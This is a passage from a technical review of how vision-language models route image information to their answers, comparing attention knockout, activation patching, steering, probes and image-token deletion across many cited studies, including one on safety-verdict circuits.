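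The explanation has gaps, because *Pathways* didn't repeat the original experiments. It tested knockout on the naming questions only in Qwen, where blocking the entire image from the answer position didn't reduce performance. In LLaVA, blocking just the object and its surroundings had reduced performance by up to a third. So either LLaVA is less able than Qwen to use another route for these questions, or the unblocked patches pushed it toward wrong answers.

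Other evidence also suggests that the models differ in this respect. Blocking attention from LLaVA's answer position to the question lowered accuracy by 20 to 38 points on four of the seven natural-image sets about relations and localization. In Qwen, the largest loss on any of these sets was 6.9 points. Zhang and colleagues might have found a much weaker text-mediated route if they had studied Qwen, simply because information in Qwen has a better alternative route.

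### Layers in which either source is enough

In some layers, the image tokens and the tokens after them each hold enough information to produce the answer. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues located these layers in seven models in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026). They blurred images, darkened them or added noise until the model gave a wrong answer. Then, in each layer, they restored the clean-image states of either all the image tokens or all the tokens after the image.

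In the first layer tested, restoring the image tokens repaired 92% to 100% of the answers, and restoring the later tokens repaired 1% to 3%. By the last layer tested, this had reversed. In between was a band of layers in which either group alone repaired at least half of the answers. It was narrow in LLaVA-1.5-7B, from about layer 8.7 to layer 10.0, and widest in Gemma 4, from layer 22.0 to layer 26.4. (The decimals come from interpolating between layers.)

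In their design, testing whether the clean image states are necessary is the same experiment as testing whether the clean later states are sufficient. Everything before the image is identical in the clean and degraded runs, so only the image states and the later states matter in a given layer. Putting degraded image states into the clean run leaves the model with degraded image states and clean later states. Putting clean later states into the degraded run produces the same combination. The two tests are equivalent only because these two groups cover every position that differs, including the special tokens. They are not equivalent in *Pathways*, which leaves those tokens out.

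Bhutani and colleagues also ran a knockout on clean images, blocking all later tokens from the image from a chosen layer onward. They looked for the layer at which half of the answers that depend on the image survived:

| Model and questions | Half of the answers survive a knockout from layer | Restoring the image tokens still repairs half until layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMBench | 10.1 | 10.0 |
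| Qwen2-VL-7B, MMBench | 12.9 | 14.1 |
| Gemma 4, MMBench | 22.3 | 26.4 |
| Gemma 4, GQA | 22.6 | 22.4 |

On MMBench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about images, Gemma 4 often no longer needed the image after layer 22, but clean image tokens could still correct a wrong answer up to layer 26. Between those layers, the image was therefore sufficient to correct an answer but often not necessary. This gap is uncertain because it was clear for only two of the three kinds of image damage and did not appear on GQA.

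These results concern when the transfer happens. They can't distinguish the direct route from the route through the text, because the later tokens include the answer position.

### Backup heads in text-only models

Researchers had seen models compensate for missing parts well before they used knockout to study how models process images. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues identified three attention heads that copy "Mary" to the output. When they knocked out all three, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally did little or none of this copying had taken over. They named eight of these heads backup name movers.

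When part of a language model is disabled, later parts can compensate. One suspected cause is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with output from another prompt, and layer 20 increased its contribution to the answer. When they disabled a middle layer, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of what was lost, measured across factual prompts.

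Some of this compensation comes from later layers suppressing the answer less, rather than from other heads taking over. McGrath and colleagues found that late feed-forward steps usually push down the leading answer, and push less when an earlier layer has stopped promoting it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in ordinary runs of five of the seven model families studied. Each layer partly cancels what the previous layer added, by an amount that depends on how much that layer added. If a knockout makes one layer add less, the next may have less to cancel.

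Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, identified an even simpler mechanism. Before computing the output, a model divides its final hidden state by a number proportional to the state's length. Removing a head usually shortens the state, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to an answer's score of 15, and removing it enlarges the rest by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other part of the model has changed its behavior. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair. They also found that repair of single heads was common across model families but varied widely between tokens, from almost none to more than the original loss.

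*Pathways* describes the rerouting in multimodal models as stronger than in these earlier cases, because the models kept almost all of their accuracy. But the earlier studies measured changes in the answer's score, which can fall considerably before the answer changes. Until someone measures both kinds of model the same way, the comparison doesn't show that multimodal models compensate better.

### A backup or a second source?

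The *Pathways* results for recognition don't require the model to do anything different under a block, although the word "rerouting" suggests that it does. Suppose the direct route always adds 12 to the score of "right" minus the score of "left", and the text-mediated route always adds 6. With both routes intact, the difference is 18, which makes "right" practically certain when there are only two possible answers.

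If we block the direct route, the difference falls to 6 and the model still gives "right" a probability of 99.8%. If we instead patch the question tokens with states from the mirrored photo, they subtract 6 while the image still adds 12. The probability of "right" is again 99.8%, and the restoration score is only 0.002. Replacing the image with noise leaves the 6 from the question tokens, which is enough for the right answer. All three results match those for recognition, even though the model used both routes throughout and did not switch between them.

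The restoration score is misleading here because it uses probabilities, which hardly change when one source clearly outweighs the other. Measured by the score difference instead, the patch's effect would have been a change from 18 to 6, which is a third of the possible change from 18 to −18 and equals the text route's share of the evidence. A restoration score near zero therefore shows that the image outweighed the question tokens, but not that the model doesn't normally use them.

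Blocking both routes as well as each one alone would help to distinguish a second source from a backup. The table gives the score difference for the model just described and for one that relies on its question tokens only when the direct route fails:

| Routes blocked | Both routes always contribute | Text-mediated route is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 12 |
| Text-mediated | 12 | 12 |
| Direct | 6 | 6 |
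| Both | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of blocking the text-mediated route while the direct one is open | 6 | 0 |
| Effect of blocking it after the direct one is closed | 6 | 6 |

Both models would have the same accuracy in every row. Only the last two rows distinguish them, because blocking a backup route has a larger effect once the main route is blocked.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) turn this comparison into a method for finding backup attention heads. They remove a known set of main heads and rank every other head by how much its effect on the output grows. They also prove that tests on the intact model can't always find backups, because a fully dormant one can look the same in those tests as a head that does nothing.

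On the GPT-2 sentences about Mary and John, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but lowered the figure to about 40%, so the result depended on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues then held the selected heads at their normal output, the model could no longer compensate well, which is good evidence that these heads change what they do when others are removed.

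*Pathways* blocks each route separately and reports no run with both blocked, so its knockouts can't be used for this comparison. That run would be easy to add, but it would also have to block the special tokens. Blocking the image before the softmax also shifts attention to the remaining tokens, which can increase the text-mediated route's contribution and look like a backup even if nothing else in the model responds. Setting the image's attention weights to zero after the softmax would avoid this.

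## Checking knockout results with other methods

A knockout can miss a path that a model uses or do damage that looks like lost information. Other methods mostly have different weaknesses, so a result is more credible when several methods agree. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, a study of safety verdicts, provides the most thorough comparison, applying knockout, activation patching, steering and probes to the same inputs.

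### Pairs that differ in one detail

The researchers gave each model an image and a request, and told it to answer "Yes" if the combination was safe and "No" if it was unsafe. They built 57 text pairs and 60 image pairs. Each text pair has one image and two requests that differ in one word. For a photo of a railing at a cliff edge, one request asks about standing behind the railing and the other about standing beyond it. Each image pair has one request and two images that differ only inside one edited region, which covers a median of 2.65% of the image. For example, when the request asks whether the user can cross the street, the edit changes the traffic light to red.

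As with the mirrored bedroom photo, any difference in the later text's hidden states between the two runs of an image pair must come from the image. Adding random noise to the image tokens, the usual way to corrupt an input, gave a weaker contrast, turning an "unsafe" verdict into a "safe" one for only 28 of 66 image pairs.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. For knockout and patching, the researchers kept only the pairs on which a model got both verdicts right, so the image-pair results come from 28 pairs for Qwen, 15 for InternVL and 23 for Gemma. For knockout, they measured what fraction of the gap between the two verdicts remained.

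### Does patching confirm the text-mediated route?

For image pairs, blocking the answer position from attending to any image tokens left at least 92% of the gap, even when every layer was blocked at once. Blocking the text after the image from attending to the image left 24% to 56%, depending on the model. Blocking the answer position from attending to that text, including the template tokens, left 32% to 73%.

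These figures are consistent with image information reaching the answer through the text. But the first figure could also come from rerouting, as *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* found for recognition, so the researchers patched the same pairs. They copied the states of the text after the image from the safe run into the unsafe run, leaving the image tokens unchanged. At the best layer, the average restoration score was between 0.59 and 0.94. The text therefore strongly influenced the verdict even though the answer position could still attend to the image of the hazard. This is good evidence that the direct route from image to answer matters little for these questions.

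Patching the answer position had almost no effect before a certain layer, with scores of 0.01 to 0.03. From that layer on, it restored 91% to 96% of the safe verdict. The researchers call this the handoff layer and define it as the first layer where the average score exceeds 0.5.

Gemma's image pairs fit the pattern less well, because blocking the answer position from the text left 73% of the gap. The answer position may have read the text outside the six blocked layers, or it may have used the image instead. Blocking it from the text and the image together, in a test like the earlier double block on text pairs, could help distinguish these explanations.

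### Comparing the layers

Steering means adding a fixed vector to a hidden state and measuring how the output changes. Here the vector was the average difference between the safe and unsafe states at the answer position, calculated from other pairs. A linear probe is a simple classifier, used here to predict the model's verdict from a hidden state. The researchers scored the probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "safe" case above a random "unsafe" one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

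The table shows the layers that each method found for image pairs.

| Method | What the number marks | Qwen2.5-VL-32B (64 layers) | InternVL3-8B (28) | Gemma-3-12B (48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching safe states into the unsafe run | First layer with a score above 0.5 | 44 | 18 | 26 |
| Patching unsafe states into the safe run | The same | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| Steering | The same | 45 | 18 | 26 |
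| Steering with a vector from text pairs | The same | 44 | 19 | 26 |
| Knockout | Window where blocking the answer position from the text matters most | 40–47 | 18–21 | 22–27 |
| Probe | First layer with an AUC above 0.9 | 40 | 18 | 20 |

Some of this agreement follows from how the two methods work. Replacing an unsafe state u with a safe state s is the same as adding s − u to u. Steering adds the average of that difference over other pairs, so the two methods make nearly the same edit when the differences are similar across pairs. The steering results are evidence that they are similar, since a vector from text pairs worked on image pairs, while random vectors of the same length restored at most 5% of the verdict.

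Knockout is a more independent check, because it changes attention edges instead of hidden states. An eight-layer window can't distinguish layer 42 from layer 45, but the agreement is still informative, because only 8 of the 57 possible windows in Qwen contain layer 44, and the window that did the most harm when knocked out was one of them. The two methods also agreed in the other two models and in two newer ones, Gemma-4-26B and Muse-Glimmer-30B.

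Work on counting, a different task, points to a similar depth. When Osaka and colleagues stopped question tokens from attending to the image in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the block no longer impaired counting if it began at about layer 44. In the safety study, the text tokens' own attention to the image mattered most in layers 38 to 45.

Steering also helps to show what the model transfers, which knockout cannot. The vector might simply have stood for the word "Yes". To test this, the researchers reversed the instruction so that "Yes" meant unsafe, then added the original vector at the handoff layer. It still pushed the verdict towards safe, which was now "No", in all 65 pairs for Qwen and 45 of 47 for Gemma. (InternVL3 mostly failed to follow the reversed instruction, so they left it out.)

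Removing the component along this vector in five layers around the handoff left at most 28% of the verdict gap, while removing the direction that the output matrix uses to separate "Yes" from "No" left 98% to 100% of it.

The path isn't specific to safety. When the researchers asked a plain question about the edited detail, such as whether the light was red, the answer reached the last position at layers 44, 20 and 26. The difference between the two answers lay along another direction in the hidden state.

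### Why a probe can succeed too early

In Qwen, the probe could predict the verdict from layer 40, four layers before patching could change it. The gap was wider for text pairs in Muse-Glimmer-30B, where the probe succeeded at layer 21 and patching at layer 28.

A probe can detect a small difference if it is consistent. Suppose the answer position gathers evidence over several layers until safe and unsafe inputs are 10 units apart, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. At layer 40 the groups are only 2 units apart. Two bell curves that are two standard deviations apart give an AUC of 0.92, so the probe passes the threshold. Patching at layer 40 transfers only those 2 units, and in the next layers the answer position gathers the other 8 from the text of the unsafe run, so the verdict will probably stay the same.

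Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, observed this mismatch in a 12-layer image classifier they had trained to count black shapes. The classifier gives its answer from one special token. In the middle layers, a probe could read the count from this token with over 90% accuracy, but patching the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still adding information to the token, much as in the example above.

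They also found the opposite mismatch. Activation patching on an object's image patches in the middle layers could change the count, although probes read the count poorly from those patches. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but activation patching had no effect. A failed probe is therefore also weak evidence that the information is absent. These probes used one image patch at a time and could detect only linear patterns, so they may have missed information spread over several patches.

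A probe can also rely on features that the model does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements in the text-only model Gemma-2-9B into separate features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

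The layer a probe identifies is best treated as the point where information becomes detectable. Patching and knockout are better guides to the layers where the model depends on that information.

### From layers to attention heads

The most harmful knockout windows contain 320 heads in Qwen, 112 in InternVL3 and 96 in Gemma. To find which heads matter, the researchers blocked each head's attention from the answer position to the later text, one head at a time. They ranked the heads on half of the pairs and blocked the top 20 together on the other half, then swapped the halves. Testing on separate pairs matters because the best of 320 heads will look good partly by luck.

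The table shows how much of the verdict gap remained. "Later text" means the text after the image in image pairs and the text after the changed word in text pairs.

| Model | Pairs | All heads in the window blocked | Top 20 blocked | 20 random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Text | 51% | 67% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Image | 45% | 58% | 98% |
| InternVL3-8B | Text | 40% | 41% | 91% |
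| InternVL3-8B | Image | 32% | 35% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Text | 18% | 54% | 94% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Image | 73% | 87% | 95% |

On Qwen's text pairs, blocking 6% of the heads in the window produced two thirds of the effect of blocking all of them. The result for Gemma's image pairs is much weaker: blocking the chosen heads removed 13% of the gap, compared with 5% for random heads.

The random heads came from the same layers but did not necessarily give the text as much attention, so part of the difference may reflect how much attention each knockout removed. This can't easily explain why text pairs and image pairs relied on many of the same heads. Their top 20 shared 14, 16 and 12 heads in the three models, while random selections would share about 1, 3 and 4.

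The researchers also wrote 46 new text pairs after finalizing all their analyses. On these pairs, the original top 20 heads removed 36%, 67% and 55% of the gap, compared with 2%, 10% and 18% for random heads. The handoff layer moved by at most one layer.

### Repairing the step that fails

If visual evidence reaches the verdict through the text after the image, strengthening that step should correct some errors. The researchers looked for hazards that a model missed despite recognizing the relevant detail. Across the three models, they found 59 cases in which the model called both images safe but correctly answered a plain question about the edit in the unsafe one.

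In these cases, the edit changed the hidden states of the edited patches as much as in pairs that the model got right. But the hidden states of the text after the image moved only 9% to 20% as far toward "unsafe" as in those pairs. When the model had to answer the plain question about the same images, the text states moved 75% to 85% as far as in the pairs it got right. So the information seems to get lost between the image and the text, at a step that knockout had identified as important.

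The repair strengthens attention by adding log 32, or about 3.5, to an attention score, where knockout would add minus infinity. This multiplies the weight by 32 before the softmax rescales it. Tokens that together held 10% of a head's attention would then hold 78%. The researchers boosted the text's attention to the tenth of the image tokens that would push the text most strongly toward "unsafe". They did this from the first layer to about the handoff layer. They chose the settings on one half of the pairs and tested them on the other.

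| Change | Pairs with both verdicts right, of 180 | Missed hazards recovered, of 59 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | – |
| Boost the chosen image tokens | 93 | 32 |
| Boost as many random image tokens | 74 | 14 |
| Boost all image tokens | 77 | 12 |
| Require a higher score for "safe" | 78 | 18 |
| Steer toward "unsafe" | 66 | 14 |

The 180 cases are the 60 image pairs tested in each of the three models, and the figures for random tokens are averages of three draws.

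The boost appears to do more than make the models say "unsafe" more often. It produced 15 new false alarms among 142 safe images, while requiring a higher score for "safe" produced 12 new false alarms but corrected far fewer pairs. With the boost, the scores also ranked unsafe images below safe ones more reliably. The AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.87 in Qwen, from 0.77 to 0.82 in InternVL3 and from 0.79 to 0.80 in Gemma. The number of correct pairs rose from 15 to 30 in InternVL3 and by six in each of the other two models.

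The timing also supports the diagnosis, because applying the same boost to the same tokens in later layers recovered only 1 of the 59 hazards. However, the successful boost in Qwen covered layers 0 to 45, so it is better evidence of where the step ends than of where it begins. A narrower test boosted only the edited patches, and only in layers 38 to 45, the window that knockout had found in Qwen. It recovered 19 hazards, compared with 10 for random tokens.

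The repair also worked on MSSBench, a separate collection of 600 pairs, without further tuning. The number of correct pairs rose from 107 to 137 in Qwen, from 72 to 187 in InternVL3 and from 191 to 290 in Gemma. The number of safe images that the models classified as unsafe also rose, from 70 to 127 in total.

### Estimating information layer by layer

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tried to measure how much the image tokens and the question tokens reveal about the answer in each layer. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B on the six GQA question types that Zhang and colleagues had chosen for their knockouts.

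In each layer, they averaged the states of all image tokens into one vector V and those of all question tokens into another vector L. They then split the information that the two vectors give about a target Y into four parts:

I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

R is information that both vectors contain, U_V is information only in the image vector, and U_L is information only in the question vector. S, the synergy, is information available only from the two vectors together. If each vector alone reveals which side the door is on, that information belongs to R.

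In the intact models, U_V was highest near the first layer and then declined. U_L rose sharply from about layer 19 and made up about 82% of the total at the end. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates visual information into the states of the question tokens.

To test this, they blocked the question tokens from attending to the image tokens in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. They predicted that U_V would rise because visual information would stay in the image tokens. They also expected synergy and the total to rise because the model would have to combine its sources less efficiently. The table shows the changes in the last layer.

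| Kind of question | U_V | Synergy | Total | U_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two relations | +18.1% | +25.9% | +8.6% | +7.7% |
| Yes/no questions with "and" or "or" | +7.7% | +9.8% | +4.1% | +3.8% |
| Where an object is | 0% | +25.2% | +10.0% | +9.5% |
| What two objects have in common | −86.3% | −1.2% | −0.7% | −0.4% |
| Choose between two attributes | +6.0% | −5.0% | −2.1% | −3.3% |
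| Choose between two objects | +4.5% | −3.9% | −0.9% | −2.7% |

All three predictions held for only two of the six kinds of question. The results in the last column are a bigger problem. Closing the path in every layer left the question tokens with almost no way to get visual information, except perhaps through a special token. If U_L consisted mainly of translated visual evidence, it should have collapsed, but it fell by at most 3.3% and often rose.

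Wu and colleagues explain the increases in U_L as compensation, but the question tokens had no source for the missing information. A simpler explanation is that U_L mostly reflects the wording of the question. An appendix defines Y as the model's own score for the correct answer, and that score should depend more on the question when blocking attention removes visual evidence. This would raise U_L without any compensation.

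The estimates also have internal problems. Wu and colleagues define the first three parts as

R = min(I(V; Y), I(L; Y)), U_V = I(V; Y) − R, U_L = I(L; Y) − R

so either U_V or U_L must be zero. Yet for attribute questions in the intact model, their table lists 2.33 bits for U_V and 13.73 for U_L. The total for yes/no questions is over 15 bits, although a yes/no answer contains at most one bit. A continuous score can contain more, but 15 bits would mean that the hidden states predict it almost perfectly. The abstract puts synergy below 2%, whereas the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B average about 6% and reach 11% for choices between objects.

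Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values. The relative changes don't support the knockout findings much either, given the result for U_L.

### Deleting the image tokens

A simpler check is to delete the image tokens from a certain layer onward, so that later layers don't process them and no token can attend to them there. A knockout instead blocks chosen attention edges and leaves the image tokens in the sequence.

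Deleting the image tokens after a given layer has the same effect on the answer as blocking all later tokens from attending to the image in every remaining layer, provided that those tokens keep their original position numbers. The softmax covers the same tokens in both cases, and nothing attends to the image tokens' later states. Deletion is therefore a very broad knockout, and it inflates the remaining attention weights in the same way. It has the advantage of closing every route out of the image at once. If accuracy holds, the model didn't need the image after that layer for those questions, but a drop doesn't show which tokens were still attending to the image. Deletion also saves computation, which blocking edges normally doesn't.

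Zhang and colleagues checked their claim that image information moves to the question in the lower layers by deleting the image tokens from the last 5 to 35 layers of LLaVA-v1.6-13B, in steps of five. Deleting them from the last 20 of the 40 layers left accuracy intact and reduced inference time by about 40%. The reduction is large because the inputs averaged about 2,022 image tokens and only 11 question tokens. Fan and colleagues deleted the image tokens from layer 26 onward in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and accuracy on GQA went from 61.95% to 61.91%.

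How early the image becomes unnecessary depends on the task and the model. In *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the layer at which they could delete all image tokens without loss.

| Model | General questions | Reading text in images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | About layer 16 | About layer 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 layers) | About layer 20 | About layer 27 |

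For general questions, the result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B agrees with the safety study, which found a handoff layer of 20 in the same model. The tasks differ, but it makes sense that the image is no longer needed once the answer position has the information. For reading text in images, the model needs the image almost to the last layer, so deleting it halfway through would be a mistake. Deleting it halfway would probably also harm the safety verdicts in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, where text tokens still take information from the image in layers 38 to 45 of 64.

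The effect of deleting image tokens also depends on the length of the output. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) reports that early deletion does little harm to one-token answers, but that models need the image in deeper layers to write captions. This fits the earlier knockout results on descriptions and step-by-step reasoning, where models used the image again during the reply.

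### Deleting some tokens and keeping others

*Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) combined blocking with partial deletion. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the researchers stopped the instruction tokens from attending to the image in either the first or the last five layers. Blocking in the first five layers changed the predictions much more, while stopping random tokens from attending to the image had little effect.

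This result bears on the dispute about LLaVA's early layers. Fan and colleagues attribute most of the early damage to attention being redistributed to other tokens. But Yin and colleagues describe setting the attention weights to zero, which leaves the other weights unchanged, so redistribution can't explain their result. The image tokens may still supply something that is the same for every photo and that later layers depend on. Zeroing the weights would remove this, while Fan and colleagues' merging test would largely preserve it. The result therefore weakens one explanation of the damage without proving that the early layers transfer information about the scene.

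Yin and colleagues also argue that image tokens in deeper layers mainly exchange information with one another. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, they computed the ratio between the effect of blocking attention among image tokens and the effect of blocking attention from the text to the image. Blocking text-to-image attention had the larger effect in shallow layers, and blocking attention among image tokens had the larger effect in deeper ones. But a ratio can be large even when both effects are tiny, and the deletion results suggest that both are tiny in the last layers.

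Their pruning method, HiMAP, deletes half of the image tokens at layer 2 and three quarters of the rest at layer 8, leaving 72 of 576. With HiMAP, LLaVA-1.5-7B used 24% of the usual computation for image tokens and reached 58.4% accuracy on TextVQA, compared with 58.2% for the full model. As with Kaduri and colleagues' compressed context, a small part of the image was enough. But the 72 tokens stay in the model to the end, so the result doesn't show that the image becomes unnecessary after layer 8.

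The choice of tokens mattered most at the first cut, where HiMAP keeps the image tokens that receive the most attention from the instruction. When Yin and colleagues instead kept the ones that received the most attention from other image tokens, and made no second cut, accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 67.9% to 62.4%. This supports the idea that useful information is already moving from particular patches to the text in the early layers. At the second cut, accuracy differed by only 1.2 points between the two methods.

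HiMAP makes its second cut at layer 15 for captions and open-ended answers. In the tests in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, deleting tokens at random did at least as well as five established pruning methods by about that depth in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A method's success at pruning there may therefore depend little on its account of how information flows.

### When patching points to the image

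Patching results don't always support the text-mediated route. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested whether models shown a familiar object in the wrong color, such as a blue banana, would answer with the color in the picture or the usual one. The researchers copied hidden states between runs on the miscolored picture and a normal one. Copying only the text tokens' states changed at most 2% of answers in any of nine models. Copying only the image tokens' states produced 97% to 101% of the full effect in the LLaVA family and DeepSeek-Janus, and 70% in Qwen2-VL.

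This seems to contradict the safety study, but the tasks differ in a way that has affected earlier results. A question about a banana's color normally doesn't contain the answer, and models often take such answers directly from the image tokens. The depth of the patch may also matter, because in early layers the image tokens hold nearly all the visual information in any model. Patching the text tokens there would change little, whichever route the model uses later. In Qwen2-VL, neither the image tokens nor the text tokens alone accounted for the full effect, which suggests that some visual information had already moved into the text tokens. Patching each group separately at every layer, with and without color options in the question, would show how much of the disagreement comes from depth and how much from the task.
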